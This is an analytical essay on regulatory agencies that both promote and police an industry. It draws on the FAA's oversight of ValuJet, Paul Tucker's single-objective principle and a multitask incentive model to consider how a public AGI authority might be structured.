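# Promotion and safety mandates in one technology agency, and what they imply for an AGI authority

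## What it means for one agency to promote an industry and police it

Governments have sometimes given one agency two legal duties toward the same industry, to help it grow and to keep it safe. This is called a dual mandate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had one from 1958 to 1996. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, Congress charged the agency with regulating air commerce to promote both its development and its safety, and with encouraging civil aviation in general. Critics of dual mandates fear that an agency responsible for an industry's growth will go easy on its dangers. The same worry applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some proposals would create an AGI authority, a public body that would both build AGI and set or enforce its safety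 rules.

The FAA was responsible for both promoting and policing aviation when it oversaw ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline it had certified in October 1993. In February 1996, maintenance specialists at FAA headquarters completed a review that counted 46 regulatory violations by the airline since 1993, 20 of them still open. They advised the agency to consider recertifying ValuJet immediately, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (1997). Recertification would have made the airline prove again that it was fit to carry passengers. The Atlanta office that oversaw ValuJet did not receive the review until after the Flight 592 accident, though a headquarters employee passed on some of the concerns. On February 29, three Atlanta inspectors wrote to the airline that it did not appear to have a structure to handle its growth. The journalist Ramon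 Lopez reported that the letter also required ValuJet to get FAA approval before adding any aircraft or routes.

ValuJet kept flying, and on May 11 one of its planes crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA grounded the airline in June for "serious deficiencies" in maintenance, after the agency's head and the transportation secretary had both insisted that the airline was safe, according to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996).

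Meanwhile, the department continued to promote the industry. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* reported that on April 23, less than three weeks before the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña celebrated the 39 new jet airlines the department had certified since early 1993 and mentioned an office that helped applicants through the process. The inspector in charge of ValuJet's flight operations later testified about the airline's 1995 expansion, "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed." A commentary in FlightGlobal called the agency's promotion and safety duties largely incompatible.

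A Brookings commentary attributed the FAA's problems more to its weak capacity to oversee a changing industry than to any conflict between safety and promotion. The accident investigators' record gives this view some support. The manager in Atlanta had asked for more inspectors to oversee ValuJet, but superiors refused based on a staffing model that, according to the manager, did not account for how fast an airline was growing.

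### Tasks and independence

Promotion means helping an industry grow through money, favorable rules, publicity or help with exports. In development, the agency goes further and builds or operates the technology itself. Safety regulation means limiting the harm an activity can do, by writing rules, licensing, inspecting and, as a last resort, ordering someone to stop.

An agency holds all of these powers by delegation, meaning that a legislature has given public powers to a body that voters do not elect. Elected politicians keep more control over some agencies than others. An independent agency can use its powers to pursue a legislated goal without day-to-day political direction. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, gives three criteria for independence: control over the agency's own policy instruments, job security for its policymakers, and a budget that legislators do not reset every year.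 The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets all three, but the Securities and Exchange Commission fails the third because Congress votes its money annually. The FAA is not independent either, since it is part of the Department of Transportation. A dual mandate and independence are therefore separate properties, and an argument against giving several goals to an independent agency does not automatically apply to one that takes orders from a cabinet secretary.

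Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, a review of research on how governments design regulators, sort the choices along two dimensions. One is vertical structure, the agency's relation to elected politicians. Legislators can loosen that relation by allowing the removal of an agency's head only for good cause, by putting a board with fixed terms and partisan balance in charge, or by funding the agency through fees. They lose some accountability but gain expertise and credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because it is hard to break. A telephone company, for example, will invest in a network more readily if it trusts that the rules will last. Formal provisions can give a misleading picture of an agency's independence. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank changes is a better guide to the bank's real independence than anything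 in its statute.

A dual mandate is a matter of an agency's horizontal structure, meaning the breadth of its tasks. A legislature can build a regulator around a problem, as with the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, around a kind of task, such as antitrust litigation, or around an industry, as Norway did with its Petroleum Safety Authority. An industry-based agency seems the most likely to acquire promotional duties, since it already knows the firms, though the Norwegian example shows that it need not.

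An agency with several goals faces what researchers call priority goal ambiguity, or leeway in deciding which goal comes first. Carrigan and Poole cite statistical work by Carrigan, which found that American regulators that also ran substantial non-regulatory programs were worse on average at achieving their goals than agencies that mainly regulate or hardly regulate at all. One possible reason, based on staff surveys, is that employees of the mixed agencies were less sure how their own jobs connected to the agency's priorities. These results concern performance in general, not accidents. Legislators also do not assign missions at random, so some of the gap may exist because the mixed agencies were given harder jobs.

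### Three arrangements

People use the language of conflicting mandates for at least three different things.

An agency may promote private firms and also regulate them, as the FAA did with airlines. It may build or run a technology and regulate itself, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did in the late 1940s, when it owned the country's reactors and weapons plants and answered for their safety. Or it may pursue two public goals with no industry to promote, as the Federal Reserve does when it aims at both high employment and stable prices. (Economists often call that pair of goals a "dual mandate" as well, which causes some confusion.)

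These categories overlap. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated their reactors while still running its own. The FAA regulates airlines but also operates the air traffic control system. The differences still affect what one can learn from each case. When an agency that promotes airlines grounds one of them, the airline bears most of the loss, and the agency's record of promoting growth suffers a little. An agency that halts its own reactor idles its own staff and may have to admit its own mistake. It also has no separate company to inspect at arm's length. An AGI authority would belong with the agencies that regulate what they build, so experience with airlines would apply to it only in part.

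Central banks are even less like an agency that both promotes and polices an industry. Balancing jobs against inflation is hard, but neither goal has a client industry that profits when the bank sacrifices the other. Carrigan and Poole point to some evidence that combining regulation with non-regulatory work causes more trouble than other combinations of tasks, which is a reason not to treat all agencies with two goals alike.

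### Conflicting goals, conflicts of interest and capture

Public argument after a disaster often conflates three complaints: conflicting goals, conflicts of interest and regulatory capture. An agency has conflicting goals when its assignment includes two aims and doing more for one means doing less for the other. Officials or agencies have a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose something of their own, such as money, a career or a reputation, from a decision they are supposed to make for the public. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

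Officers of the old US Immigration and Naturalization Service had to find and remove illegal immigrants and also ease the entry of foreign farm workers. These duties conflicted, and the conflict did not depend on anyone holding a private stake or any industry bending the rules. Carrigan and Poole report that morale was low.

A conflict of interest can also arise in an agency with a single goal. An inspector whose only duty is safety has a conflict if they own shares in a company they inspect, even if they grade it fairly. An institution's stake also does not always favor industry. At the time of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the offshore regulator paid part of its costs from fees that companies owed on leases that were not producing oil. Its budget, if it influenced anyone, gave officials a reason to hold the companies back, although many commentators blamed the fee funding after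 the spill.

Capture is the hardest of the three to establish. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in a passage from *Preventing Regulatory Capture* quoted in Philip Wallach's review, say it occurs when regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself." Their definition covers the content of the law as well as its application, so capture can occur without a conflict of goals in the agency or a conflict of interest among its staff. For example, manufacturers might persuade a legislature to set a safety limit so loose that no product could fail it, and honest inspectors with one goal and no shares might then enforce that limit to the letter.

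The historical example people usually cite is weak evidence of regulatory capture. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, because with age it would come to share the railroads' views. The commission had no duty to promote railroads, so Olney was describing how capture might happen without a dual mandate. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records an interested party's prediction and is not evidence that the commission did what he expected. They apply the same standard to a more recent case, in which a telecommunications commissioner cast pivotal votes for industry-friendly decisions and left about a year later for a senior job at a regulated company. They find capture plausible there but would want more evidence before calling it proved. The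 same caution applies to David Hinson, who headed the FAA in 1996 and had once run a start-up airline.

A dual mandate makes capture even harder to diagnose. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that "the public interest" is difficult to define and suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. But if the statute itself orders the agency to promote the industry, an official who helps an airline expand may look captured to outsiders while doing what the law requires. By Carpenter's standard, the fault would then lie with the legislature.

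### Remedies, from the weakest to the strongest

The mildest remedy is to reword the statute. Congress did this for the FAA in October 1996, when it removed language about promoting aviation. Peña had said that the change would give the agency "a single primary mission: safety." Analysts told The Christian Science Monitor that a change on paper would not be enough without a change of culture. The same staff still deal with the same airlines afterward, though new wording can remove a legal justification for leniency.

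A legislature can instead keep both goals and rank them. The strictest form is a lexicographic ordering, in which the second goal counts only when options are equal on the first. Under this rule, an aviation agency could consider airlines' costs only when choosing between equally safe procedures. When the law doesn't rank the goals, agencies tend to do so themselves, and they don't always put safety first. The US Forest Service traditionally put timber ahead of its other responsibilities, such as wildlife and water. Carrigan and Poole note that this helped rangers scattered across the country make fairly consistent decisions. Agencies may even rank goals by convenience. American workplace regulators have spent more effort on accidents than on long-term health risks because accidents are easier to identify.

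Internal separation gives the conflicting tasks to different boards or staffs inside one body. Tucker proposes that the law create a separate policy committee for each mission, with most members of each committee serving on no other. Managers can do something similar less formally by setting up separate reporting lines, placing groups in different cities, or hiring engineers for one task and auditors for another. But these divisions also block cooperation, and legislatures often combine tasks to get that cooperation. Carrigan finds in *Structured to Fail?* that regulators with several purposes perform worse even after accounting for confusion over goals, and attributes this to internal divisions that prevent collaboration.

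The strongest remedy is organizational separation, which gives promotion and regulation to different bodies. For nuclear power, Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires each party to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy. The rule therefore covers bodies that use nuclear energy as well as those that promote it. The treaty had 95 parties in April 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2024). More generally, the OECD's *The Governance of Regulators* advises governments to set regulators' functions so that decisions are free of conflict of interest, bias or improper influence.

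Splitting an agency has its own drawbacks. The two bodies may duplicate work, argue over jurisdiction or fail to share what they know, and Carrigan argues that keeping even conflicting goals in one agency can sometimes be better than dividing them. An intermediate option is to keep the agency whole and give an outside body a say over the goal it is likely to neglect. Under the US Endangered Species Act, for example, an agency whose plans might harm a protected species must first consult the Fish and Wildlife Service.

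How separate two bodies are also depends on the level of government considered. Carrigan and Poole observe that the number of missions grows from division to agency to ministry, so a split at one level can leave the conflict in place at the level above. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan had joined the nuclear convention and had a distinct nuclear safety agency, but that agency belonged to the ministry in charge of promoting nuclear power.

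## The rule that an unelected body should have one objective

In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out a theory of when democracies should hand power to people whom voters cannot remove. The theory includes two of the remedies for a dual mandate: ranking the goals and giving them to separate boards. Tucker's rule about goals allows a body to have several under certain conditions.

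### What Tucker requires

Legislators must first decide whether to create an independent agency at all. Tucker thinks they should do so only after wide public debate, and only if seven criteria hold:

1. Legislators can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. Government has trouble committing credibly to a settled policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the policy tools to work, and a community of relevant experts exists outside the agency.
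5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or materially shift political power.
6. The legislature has the capacity to oversee the agency's conduct and, separately, to judge whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. Society can confer enough esteem on officials to help bind them to the goal.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints these criteria and five precepts for delegating, which cover purposes and powers, procedures, published operating principles, transparency and emergencies. Under the precept on purposes, legislators should give the agency an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can broadly understand, and "if there are multiple objectives, they should be lexicographic." Elsewhere in the book, Tucker asks for a hierarchy "wherever possible" and explains that the top objective then constrains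 the pursuit of the others.

Tucker treats missions separately from objectives. A mission is a whole function, such as setting interest rates or supervising banks. An agency may have several missions under four constraints:

- The missions are intrinsically connected, each one faces a problem of credible commitment and meets the other criteria, and combining them should give materially better results.
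- Each mission has its own objectives and limits.
- Each has its own policy board, and only a minority of members serve on all the boards.
- Each board knows what the others are debating as well as what they do.

The single-objective principle is that an independent agency should have one objective, or several that legislators have ranked or assigned to separate policy boards. Tucker's earlier version, in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be "Emergency Institutions"?* (2015), required the missions to be "inextricably linked," which sounds like a stricter test.

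Promotion and safety fit this scheme awkwardly. Separate boards can work when each goal has its own tools, for instance if one board makes export loans and another licenses aircraft. But a decision to ground an airline affects both growth and safety, and two boards cannot both make the final decision. Such cases require a ranking of the goals. Promotion alone may also fail Tucker's criteria, because choosing which firms get public money or favorable rules is often a choice about distribution.

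### The argument for ranking

The argument for the rule begins with accountability. Legislators can judge an agency only against a goal they have stated, because otherwise officials can claim success by whatever measure suits them at the time. New Zealand's parliament acted on this idea in December 1989, when it unanimously passed the law that created the world's first inflation-targeting regime. Walsh (2015) describes the law as part of a larger reform meant to make government ministries more accountable by giving them clear objectives.

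A second goal of equal rank weakens this check, because an agency that fails on one goal can point to the other. Aviation officials can respond to an increase in crashes by saying that air travel grew as the legislature wanted, or to airline bankruptcies by saying that they were protecting passengers.

An agency with two goals can't always excuse failure at one by pointing to the other. It has no excuse if it misses both, and legislators could limit excuses further by setting a standard for each goal, such as a maximum crash rate and a minimum number of new routes. The goals don't need to be ranked as long as the agency can meet both standards, but when it can't, it has no instructions on which to put first.

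The third premise is that trading one goal against another is a choice about values, and such choices belong to elected representatives. Engineers can estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent and economists can estimate what it would add to fares, but neither has special authority on how much a prevented death is worth. Tucker argues that equally ranked goals leave officials free to apply their own view of the right balance, which in effect means taking over the legislature's job.

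The argument depends mostly on this third premise, which applies fully only to independent agencies. When a cabinet secretary decides how to balance competing objectives, voters can punish the government for the decision. In a 2018 lecture, Tucker said that the president's day-to-day influence over the US Environmental Protection Agency gives its decisions some democratic cover.

### Credible commitment

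In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that the most compelling reason for a democracy to have independent agencies is credible commitment, and central banking is the standard example. Expertise is not enough of a reason, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decisions to politicians. Accountability is a reason to give independent agencies clear goals, but it doesn't explain why a democracy would want them.

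Suppose a government promises 2 percent inflation, and workers and firms agree on wages with that figure in mind. Before an election, the government cuts interest rates. Hiring picks up for a while and inflation rises to 4 percent. In the next round of wage talks, workers expect 4 percent inflation and ask for wages to match. Employment falls back to where it was, but inflation stays at 4 percent. Because people can see this coming, they doubt the promise from the start. Tucker (2022) notes in *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes* that even politicians who care only about the public's welfare are tempted to break such a promise. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, and a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it famous.

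A government can commit itself to a monetary policy by giving control of interest rates to officials it cannot easily dismiss or overrule. The economist Bennett McCallum objected that this may only move the problem, since it doesn't explain why the officials would keep to the policy. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, finds an answer in work by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, who modeled a technocrat motivated by the esteem that comes from carrying out an assigned task. That motive works only if other people can tell whether the technocrat has succeeded. As Tucker writes, "Ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all."

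Leaders' desire for esteem is another reason for legislators to keep an agency's functions narrow. With more functions, an agency's leaders have more ways to win prestige without doing the job that justified their independence. Tucker imagines a central banker with a public reputation for fighting climate change and inequality, who might not much mind criticism over rising prices.

Two decades before Tucker's book, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that politicians delegate mainly to make their commitments credible. Much of his evidence comes from public utilities. A company that has built a water network cannot move the pipes elsewhere, so politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) cites the argument that nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to keep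 cities from discouraging investment in this way.

Regulators that protect the public from harm face a similar problem. Majone reports an allegation that the first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, a water pollution regulator, resigned because a minister had pressed for lenient treatment of a textile firm near the minister's own constituency. Independence is supposed to protect a regulator from such pressure. But Majone warns that elected politicians can transfer power to an agency without transferring their legitimacy. He wants to make up for this by strengthening accountability, including through published reasons for decisions, public participation and review by courts, rather than by reducing the agencies' independence.

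Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility in a 1990s essay of handing more of government to bodies like the Fed. Tucker cites the essay to show where the commitment argument leads if nothing limits it. Nearly every part of government has trouble keeping long-term promises, so credible commitment alone could justify delegating nearly everything. Tucker limits the argument with his criterion against delegating big choices on distribution and values. Blinder noted in a book on central banking that "everyone leaves tax policy in the hands of elected officials."

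### Safety first, taken literally

In a lexicographic ordering, the lower goal can only break ties. Consider an aviation agency that must put safety first and affordable travel second, and that has four options (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Fatal crashes per billion flights | Average fare |
|---|---|---|
| Present procedures | 100 | $200 |
| Stricter maintenance | 40 | $230 |
| Stricter maintenance and rebuilt cabins | 39 | $2,030 |
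| No flights | 0 | None |

Under a strict ranking, the agency would have to ban flying. That might not even save lives overall, since some travelers would drive instead. If the law ruled out a ban, the agency would have to order the rebuilt cabins. These would prevent one more crash per billion flights than stricter maintenance alone, for an extra $1,800 a ticket. If every crash killed everyone on board, the cost would be $1.8 trillion per life saved. The goal of affordable travel would almost never affect a decision, because two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk.

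Officials could soften the rule by treating small differences in risk as ties, but those differences add up. Suppose they count two options as equal when the risks differ by less than one crash per billion flights. They could then loosen procedures ten times, adding 0.9 crashes per billion flights each time, and end up with nine more without ever officially choosing growth over safety.

A legislated threshold avoids these results. Suppose the law allows at most 50 fatal crashes per billion flights and requires the agency to make travel as affordable as possible within that limit. The agency would reject the present procedures and choose stricter maintenance at $230. With a threshold, the agency chooses the option that most benefits travelers among those within the limit, whereas a strict ranking would make it choose the lowest crash rate and consider the benefit to travelers only to break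 ties.

Tucker's proposal is closer to a threshold rule than the word "lexicographic" suggests. He recommends ranking the objectives and setting a quantified standard for the top one, so that legislators can deal with lasting trade-offs, such as one that may exist between financial stability and economic growth. For environmental protection, he suggests asking what level of emissions is intolerable.

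A threshold also has a flaw, because it gives the agency no credit for safety beyond the limit. The agency would have to choose a fare of $229.90 with 50 crashes per billion flights over a fare of $230 with 10. The extra ten cents a ticket would have saved lives at $2.5 million each, a price that transport regulators in rich countries commonly accept. Legislators could fix this by also requiring any safety measure that costs less than a stated amount per life saved.

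Legislators could rely on that price alone, with no ranking or threshold. The agency would still have a stated goal and fewer excuses, and elected officials would still have made the value choice. So the argument for ranking supports the broader claim that legislators should settle the trade-off themselves, whether by ranking or another method.

### Who sets the threshold

A central bank gives up little by ranking its objectives since, in most economists' view, there is no lasting trade-off between inflation and growth. Tucker (2015), in *Microprudential Versus Macroprudential Supervision*, gives this as the reason for putting low inflation first, and thinks it tolerable for central bankers to define price stability themselves, as they do in the euro area. The choice is harder for financial stability, because no one yet knows whether limiting the risks that lead to financial crises would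 leave a country poorer in the long run. Tucker therefore says elected politicians must choose or "bless" the standard of resilience that regulators maintain.

Tucker divides such a standard into three parts: how much risk of a crisis society will tolerate, how losses spread through the financial system, and how likely shocks of various sizes are. Only the first is a political question, and researchers can study the other two. The same division would work for aviation: legislators would decide what crash rate is acceptable, and engineers would estimate how a new maintenance rule would change it. The economist Demekas likewise argues that resolving trade-offs in financial stability policy should be a political responsibility.

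In practice, politicians often approve a number that specialists have worked out. National leaders endorsed new international capital standards for banks at the G20 summit in Seoul in 2010, and the European Union's Council and Parliament later wrote them into law. Tucker counts this as democratic approval, though he calls the American version indirect because US agencies put the standards into effect through their own rules. When politicians ask an agency for a safe number, their approval is only as good as its estimates, and an agency that also has to promote the industry has a reason to understate the risks.

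A threshold may also need an exception for unusual cases. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation normally must resolve it by the method that costs the insurance fund least. To use a more expensive method that would better protect the financial system, it needs the agreement of the Treasury secretary and the Fed. Tucker accepts such political approvals if they are rare, open to legislative scrutiny and limited by clear criteria.

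Checking whether an agency has met a threshold is hard when accidents are rare. In a country with 10 million flights a year, a rate of 50 crashes per billion flights means one crash every two years on average, and a rate of 100 means one a year. If crashes occur independently, the chance of a year with none is about 61 percent at the lower rate and 37 percent at the higher one. A year without crashes is therefore weak evidence of whether the agency is doing its job, and legislators would also need measures they can observe more often, such as inspection results. Bank supervisors have begun to provide such evidence by publishing stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe downturn. Tucker calls these the most important output of supervision that outsiders can now see.

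### The housing agency and the Federal Reserve

Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2008 to oversee Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support home lending by guaranteeing mortgages. Tucker describes the agency as having to balance wider home ownership, the potential cost to taxpayers and the stability of the financial system. Requiring larger down payments, for example, lowers the risk of losses but shuts out buyers with little savings. The agency closely resembles one with a dual mandate, since it is responsible for expanding a market as well as for managing its risks.

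When Tucker wrote, the agency had a single director whom the president could remove only for cause, and it did not depend on Congress for its annual budget. It was largely free of political control, yet it decided who could buy a home and how much risk taxpayers would bear. A reviewer in The American Interest wrote that Congress had merely moved these conflicts to the agency. Tucker wants elected politicians to set a measurable limit on risk. He would also rank the agency's goals, for instance by making financial stability a constraint on the others. He objects to the single director because he thinks independent agencies should decide by committee. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Collins v. Yellen* that the president could remove the director at will. The ruling brought the agency closer to elected control, but it didn't settle how the agency should weigh its goals.

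The Federal Reserve, the best-known independent agency in the United States, fits the principle less well. Congress has told it to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices without saying which comes first. When inflation and unemployment are both high, raising interest rates helps with inflation but makes unemployment worse. Two members of the Fed's rate-setting committee could agree on every forecast and still vote differently because one cares more about jobs, and neither would be going against Congress's instructions. The treaty governing the European Central Bank, by contrast, makes price stability the primary objective.

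The Fed fills in part of the gap itself. In 2012 it published an account of what its employment and price goals meant. Tucker welcomed this step but thought the Fed should have invited public debate instead of announcing its policy. Money and Banking notes that the Fed interprets its mandate in a balanced way but emphasizes its ability to control inflation, on the grounds that forces other than monetary policy determine employment in the long run. It finds that the Fed falls short of Tucker's criteria in several respects but still considers the case for the Fed's independence compelling.

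The Fed has functioned for decades with two unranked goals, so an agency can work without ranking its goals. But the Fed has advantages that a safety agency may lack. If economists are right that low inflation does not reduce employment in the long run, the Fed's goals conflict only for limited periods. Anyone can also follow inflation and unemployment from month to month. By contrast, when an aviation agency relaxes a rule, the savings may appear at once, while a resulting crash may come years later or not at all.

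### Objections and replies

Tucker concedes that many independent regulators in rich democracies, and perhaps most, do not follow the principle and instead have several equally ranked, vague goals. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition, and Parliament has not said how to weigh these against each other. The US Federal Communications Commission has long had to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity."

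Legislators may have good reasons to pass laws that don't rank an agency's goals. A vague statute can attract votes from people who disagree about priorities, and a legislature that insisted on a ranking might pass nothing. Tucker replies that deep disagreement is a reason not to make the agency independent. If the public has no settled view on how to balance two goals, elected politicians should keep control and keep debating the balance. If there is a settled view and the statute is just badly written, the legislature can rewrite it. This reply is consistent, but it means few existing agencies fully deserve their independence. The reviewer in The American Interest reads Tucker's criteria as a guide to best practice, since politicians will keep delegating whether or not an agency meets them.

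Another objection is that ranking objectives only hides an agency's discretion. An agency with "safety first" in its statute still has to decide what counts as safe, which studies to believe and how much uncertainty to accept. If it wants to help an airline, it can describe a lenient decision as a finding that the risk is small, which makes a value choice look technical. A numerical threshold leaves less room for this than a phrase like "safe and sound," but someone still has to use judgment to estimate the crash rate.

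Tucker accepts that an agency will keep some discretion and wants its use to be visible. The agency should publish the principles it uses to interpret its goals and give reasons for each decision, so that outsiders can spot departures from those principles that suit a particular group. It should decide by committee, with one vote per member, and dissenters should explain their alternatives. These measures would probably catch inconsistency better than bias. An agency that consistently underestimated risk would pass these checks unless outside experts had the data to challenge its estimates, which may be why Tucker insists on having a community of such experts.

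Lee (2019) argues that giving each agency one core mission leaves regulatory gaps, which can lead to crises, in addition to the usual costs of splitting agencies. Tucker shares some of this concern. He doubts that single-mission agencies suit every field, particularly where one mission cannot succeed without the other and both depend on the same information. He would put separate boards in one agency to keep that information flowing while giving most officials only one job.

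An agency may also keep several unranked goals if it gives up some of its independence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has to protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise capital. Tucker thinks Congress is right to keep some control over the commission through its annual budget, since the commission has to trade off competing values. But he also thinks a regulator so close to politics is less credible when it promises to protect financial stability.

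## How a promotion goal draws effort away from safety

Tucker's argument is mostly about who should choose between conflicting goals. Dual mandates also raise a more practical worry that would remain even if legislators gave an agency perfect instructions. Officials have limited time and attention, so the more they put into helping an industry grow, the less they may put into inspecting it. Economists' standard model of this problem came from research on how companies pay their workers.

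### The multitask model

Around 1990, Americans were arguing over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that helps explain when the opponents would be right.

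In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but cannot measure them all equally well. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a larger reward for one means the worker gives up more by spending time on the others. An employer can therefore encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. If nobody can measure creative thinking, a school can encourage it only by weakening the reward for test scores. The school may even do best to pay teachers a fixed salary, although the tests measure basic skills perfectly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy a certain amount of work, so teachers on a fixed salary keep teaching and are willing to divide their time as the school asks.

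A legislature that gives an agency several tasks is in a similar position to the school. The rewards include bigger budgets, praise from politicians, good press and better jobs for officials who leave, but seldom cash. Unlike a company, a legislature controls only some of these rewards, because it can set the agency's budget but can't decide what newspapers print or which former officials airlines hire.

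### A worked example

Suppose an agency chooses how much effort to put into promotion, e₁, and into safety, e₂. It earns b₁ for each unit of promotion effort and b₂ for each unit of safety effort. The effort costs it

½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂.

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of effort on a task is harder than the one before. The number k measures how much the tasks compete. If k is 0, work on one has no effect on how hard the other is. If k is between 0 and 1, promotion makes safety work harder, perhaps because the same engineers have to do both. This is a simple case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that leaves out errors in measuring performance.

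The agency adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it earns:

b₁ = e₁ + k·e₂

b₂ = e₂ + k·e₁

Rearranging the equation for promotion gives e₁ = b₁ − k·e₂. Putting this into the equation for safety gives, as long as both efforts are positive,

e₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁) / (1 − k²).

The reward for promotion enters with a minus sign, so raising it lowers safety effort even if the reward for safety stays the same. With k = 0.5 and a safety reward of 1, the results are:

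| Reward for promotion | Promotion effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agency in this example abandons safety work only because promotion brings it greater rewards. Nobody in the example dislikes safety or has taken a favor from an airline, so a dual mandate could weaken safety without any regulatory capture.

In this model, a promotional duty does no harm if its reward is small enough, because the agency then ignores it. Deleting the duty from a statute would therefore help only if the rewards for promotion also fell. Legislators could instead raise the reward for safety, but only if they had some way to observe safety effort. When the reward for promotion is 2, they would have to raise the safety reward from 1 to 1.75 to bring safety effort back up to 1.

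### Splitting the tasks

Now suppose that two agencies each do one task, with rewards of 2 for promotion and 1 for safety. With no other task competing for its effort, each agency adds effort until the burden of adding more equals the reward. They supply 2 units of promotion and 1 of safety, whereas the combined agency supplied 2 and 0.

This comparison favors the split because it assumes that each new agency has its own full capacity, as if the legislature had paid for a second staff as large as the original. It also assumes that coordination requires no resources. If the legislature instead divides the existing staff in half, the burden of a given amount of effort doubles for each agency, and they supply only 1 unit of promotion and 0.5 of safety, which is still more safety than the combined agency's 0. But if the reward for promotion is only 1, the combined agency supplies 0.67 units of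 safety, and dividing its staff would cut this to 0.5. With these numbers, dividing a fixed staff improves safety only when the reward for promotion is above 1.25.

The tasks may also help each other, which would make k negative. Engineers who advise a manufacturer on a new aircraft, for example, might learn where it is likely to fail. If k is −0.5 and both rewards are 1, the combined agency supplies 2 units of each type of effort, while two separate, fully staffed agencies supply 1 unit of each. Whether promotion helps or hinders safety work is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between offices.

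Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer dividing many small tasks between two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The employer can then offer the first worker strong rewards without tempting that person to neglect anything important. In government, this would mean setting ambitious growth targets for a promotion agency while paying safety inspectors salaries that don't depend on output.

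They warn that employers cannot always separate tasks in this way. A factory worker who makes more goods may have to take less care over each one. Aircraft certification has the same problem, since a reviewer can usually finish sooner by checking less. Even an agency with no promotional duty would face pressure to approve aircraft quickly, because manufacturers lose money while they wait.

The model also gives a possible reason why legislators might forbid promotion outright instead of limiting it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of offices that ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2 percent of the working day. An employer may even benefit from banning a valuable activity if workers would spend too much time on it. So legislators could believe that promoting aviation is worthwhile and still want to bar the safety agency from doing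 it. The case for such bans is strongest when performance in the main job is hard to measure, as it is for accident prevention.

### Why growth usually pays better

In this model, the harm a promotional duty does to safety depends on the size of its reward, and there are reasons to expect that reward to be large. Growth is easy to see, since an official can count new airlines, jobs or exports within a year, as Peña did shortly before the ValuJet crash. The companies that benefit know who helped them, and their trade associations can thank or lobby politicians. Safety work benefits, among others, people who would otherwise have died in a crash, but they cannot know that it saved them.

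Measurement error adds to the imbalance. An aviation agency judged by a single year's crashes would get much of its reward or punishment from luck, and people who dislike risk want compensation for such gambles. In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which the tasks don't compete, the best reward for a task is its value divided by 1 + r·v, where r measures the worker's dislike of risk and v is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose growth and safety are each worth 2, r is 1, and the variance is 0 for growth and 1 for safety. The best rewards are then 2 for growth and 1 for safety. Legislators who valued the two goals equally but set each reward without considering the other would choose these rewards, which led the agency to do no safety work in the worked example.

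The agency's managers may reinforce the bias. Carrigan cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that managers tend to concentrate on the tasks of their subordinates that are easiest to measure. At the US Forest Service, for example, timber is easier to measure than the health of wildlife. Drawing on a 2009 article by the law scholar Eric Biber about agencies with many goals, and on earlier work by Herbert Kaufman, Carrigan describes how the service built its preference for timber into its hiring, training and internal oversight. Such habits could persist after the rewards that encouraged them are gone.

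Biber considers outside oversight, like that under the Endangered Species Act, as one remedy. But concentrating on one goal can sometimes help an agency. Carrigan cites research by Anne Khademian, who found that focusing on the solvency of its insurance fund helped the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation modernize its management during the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

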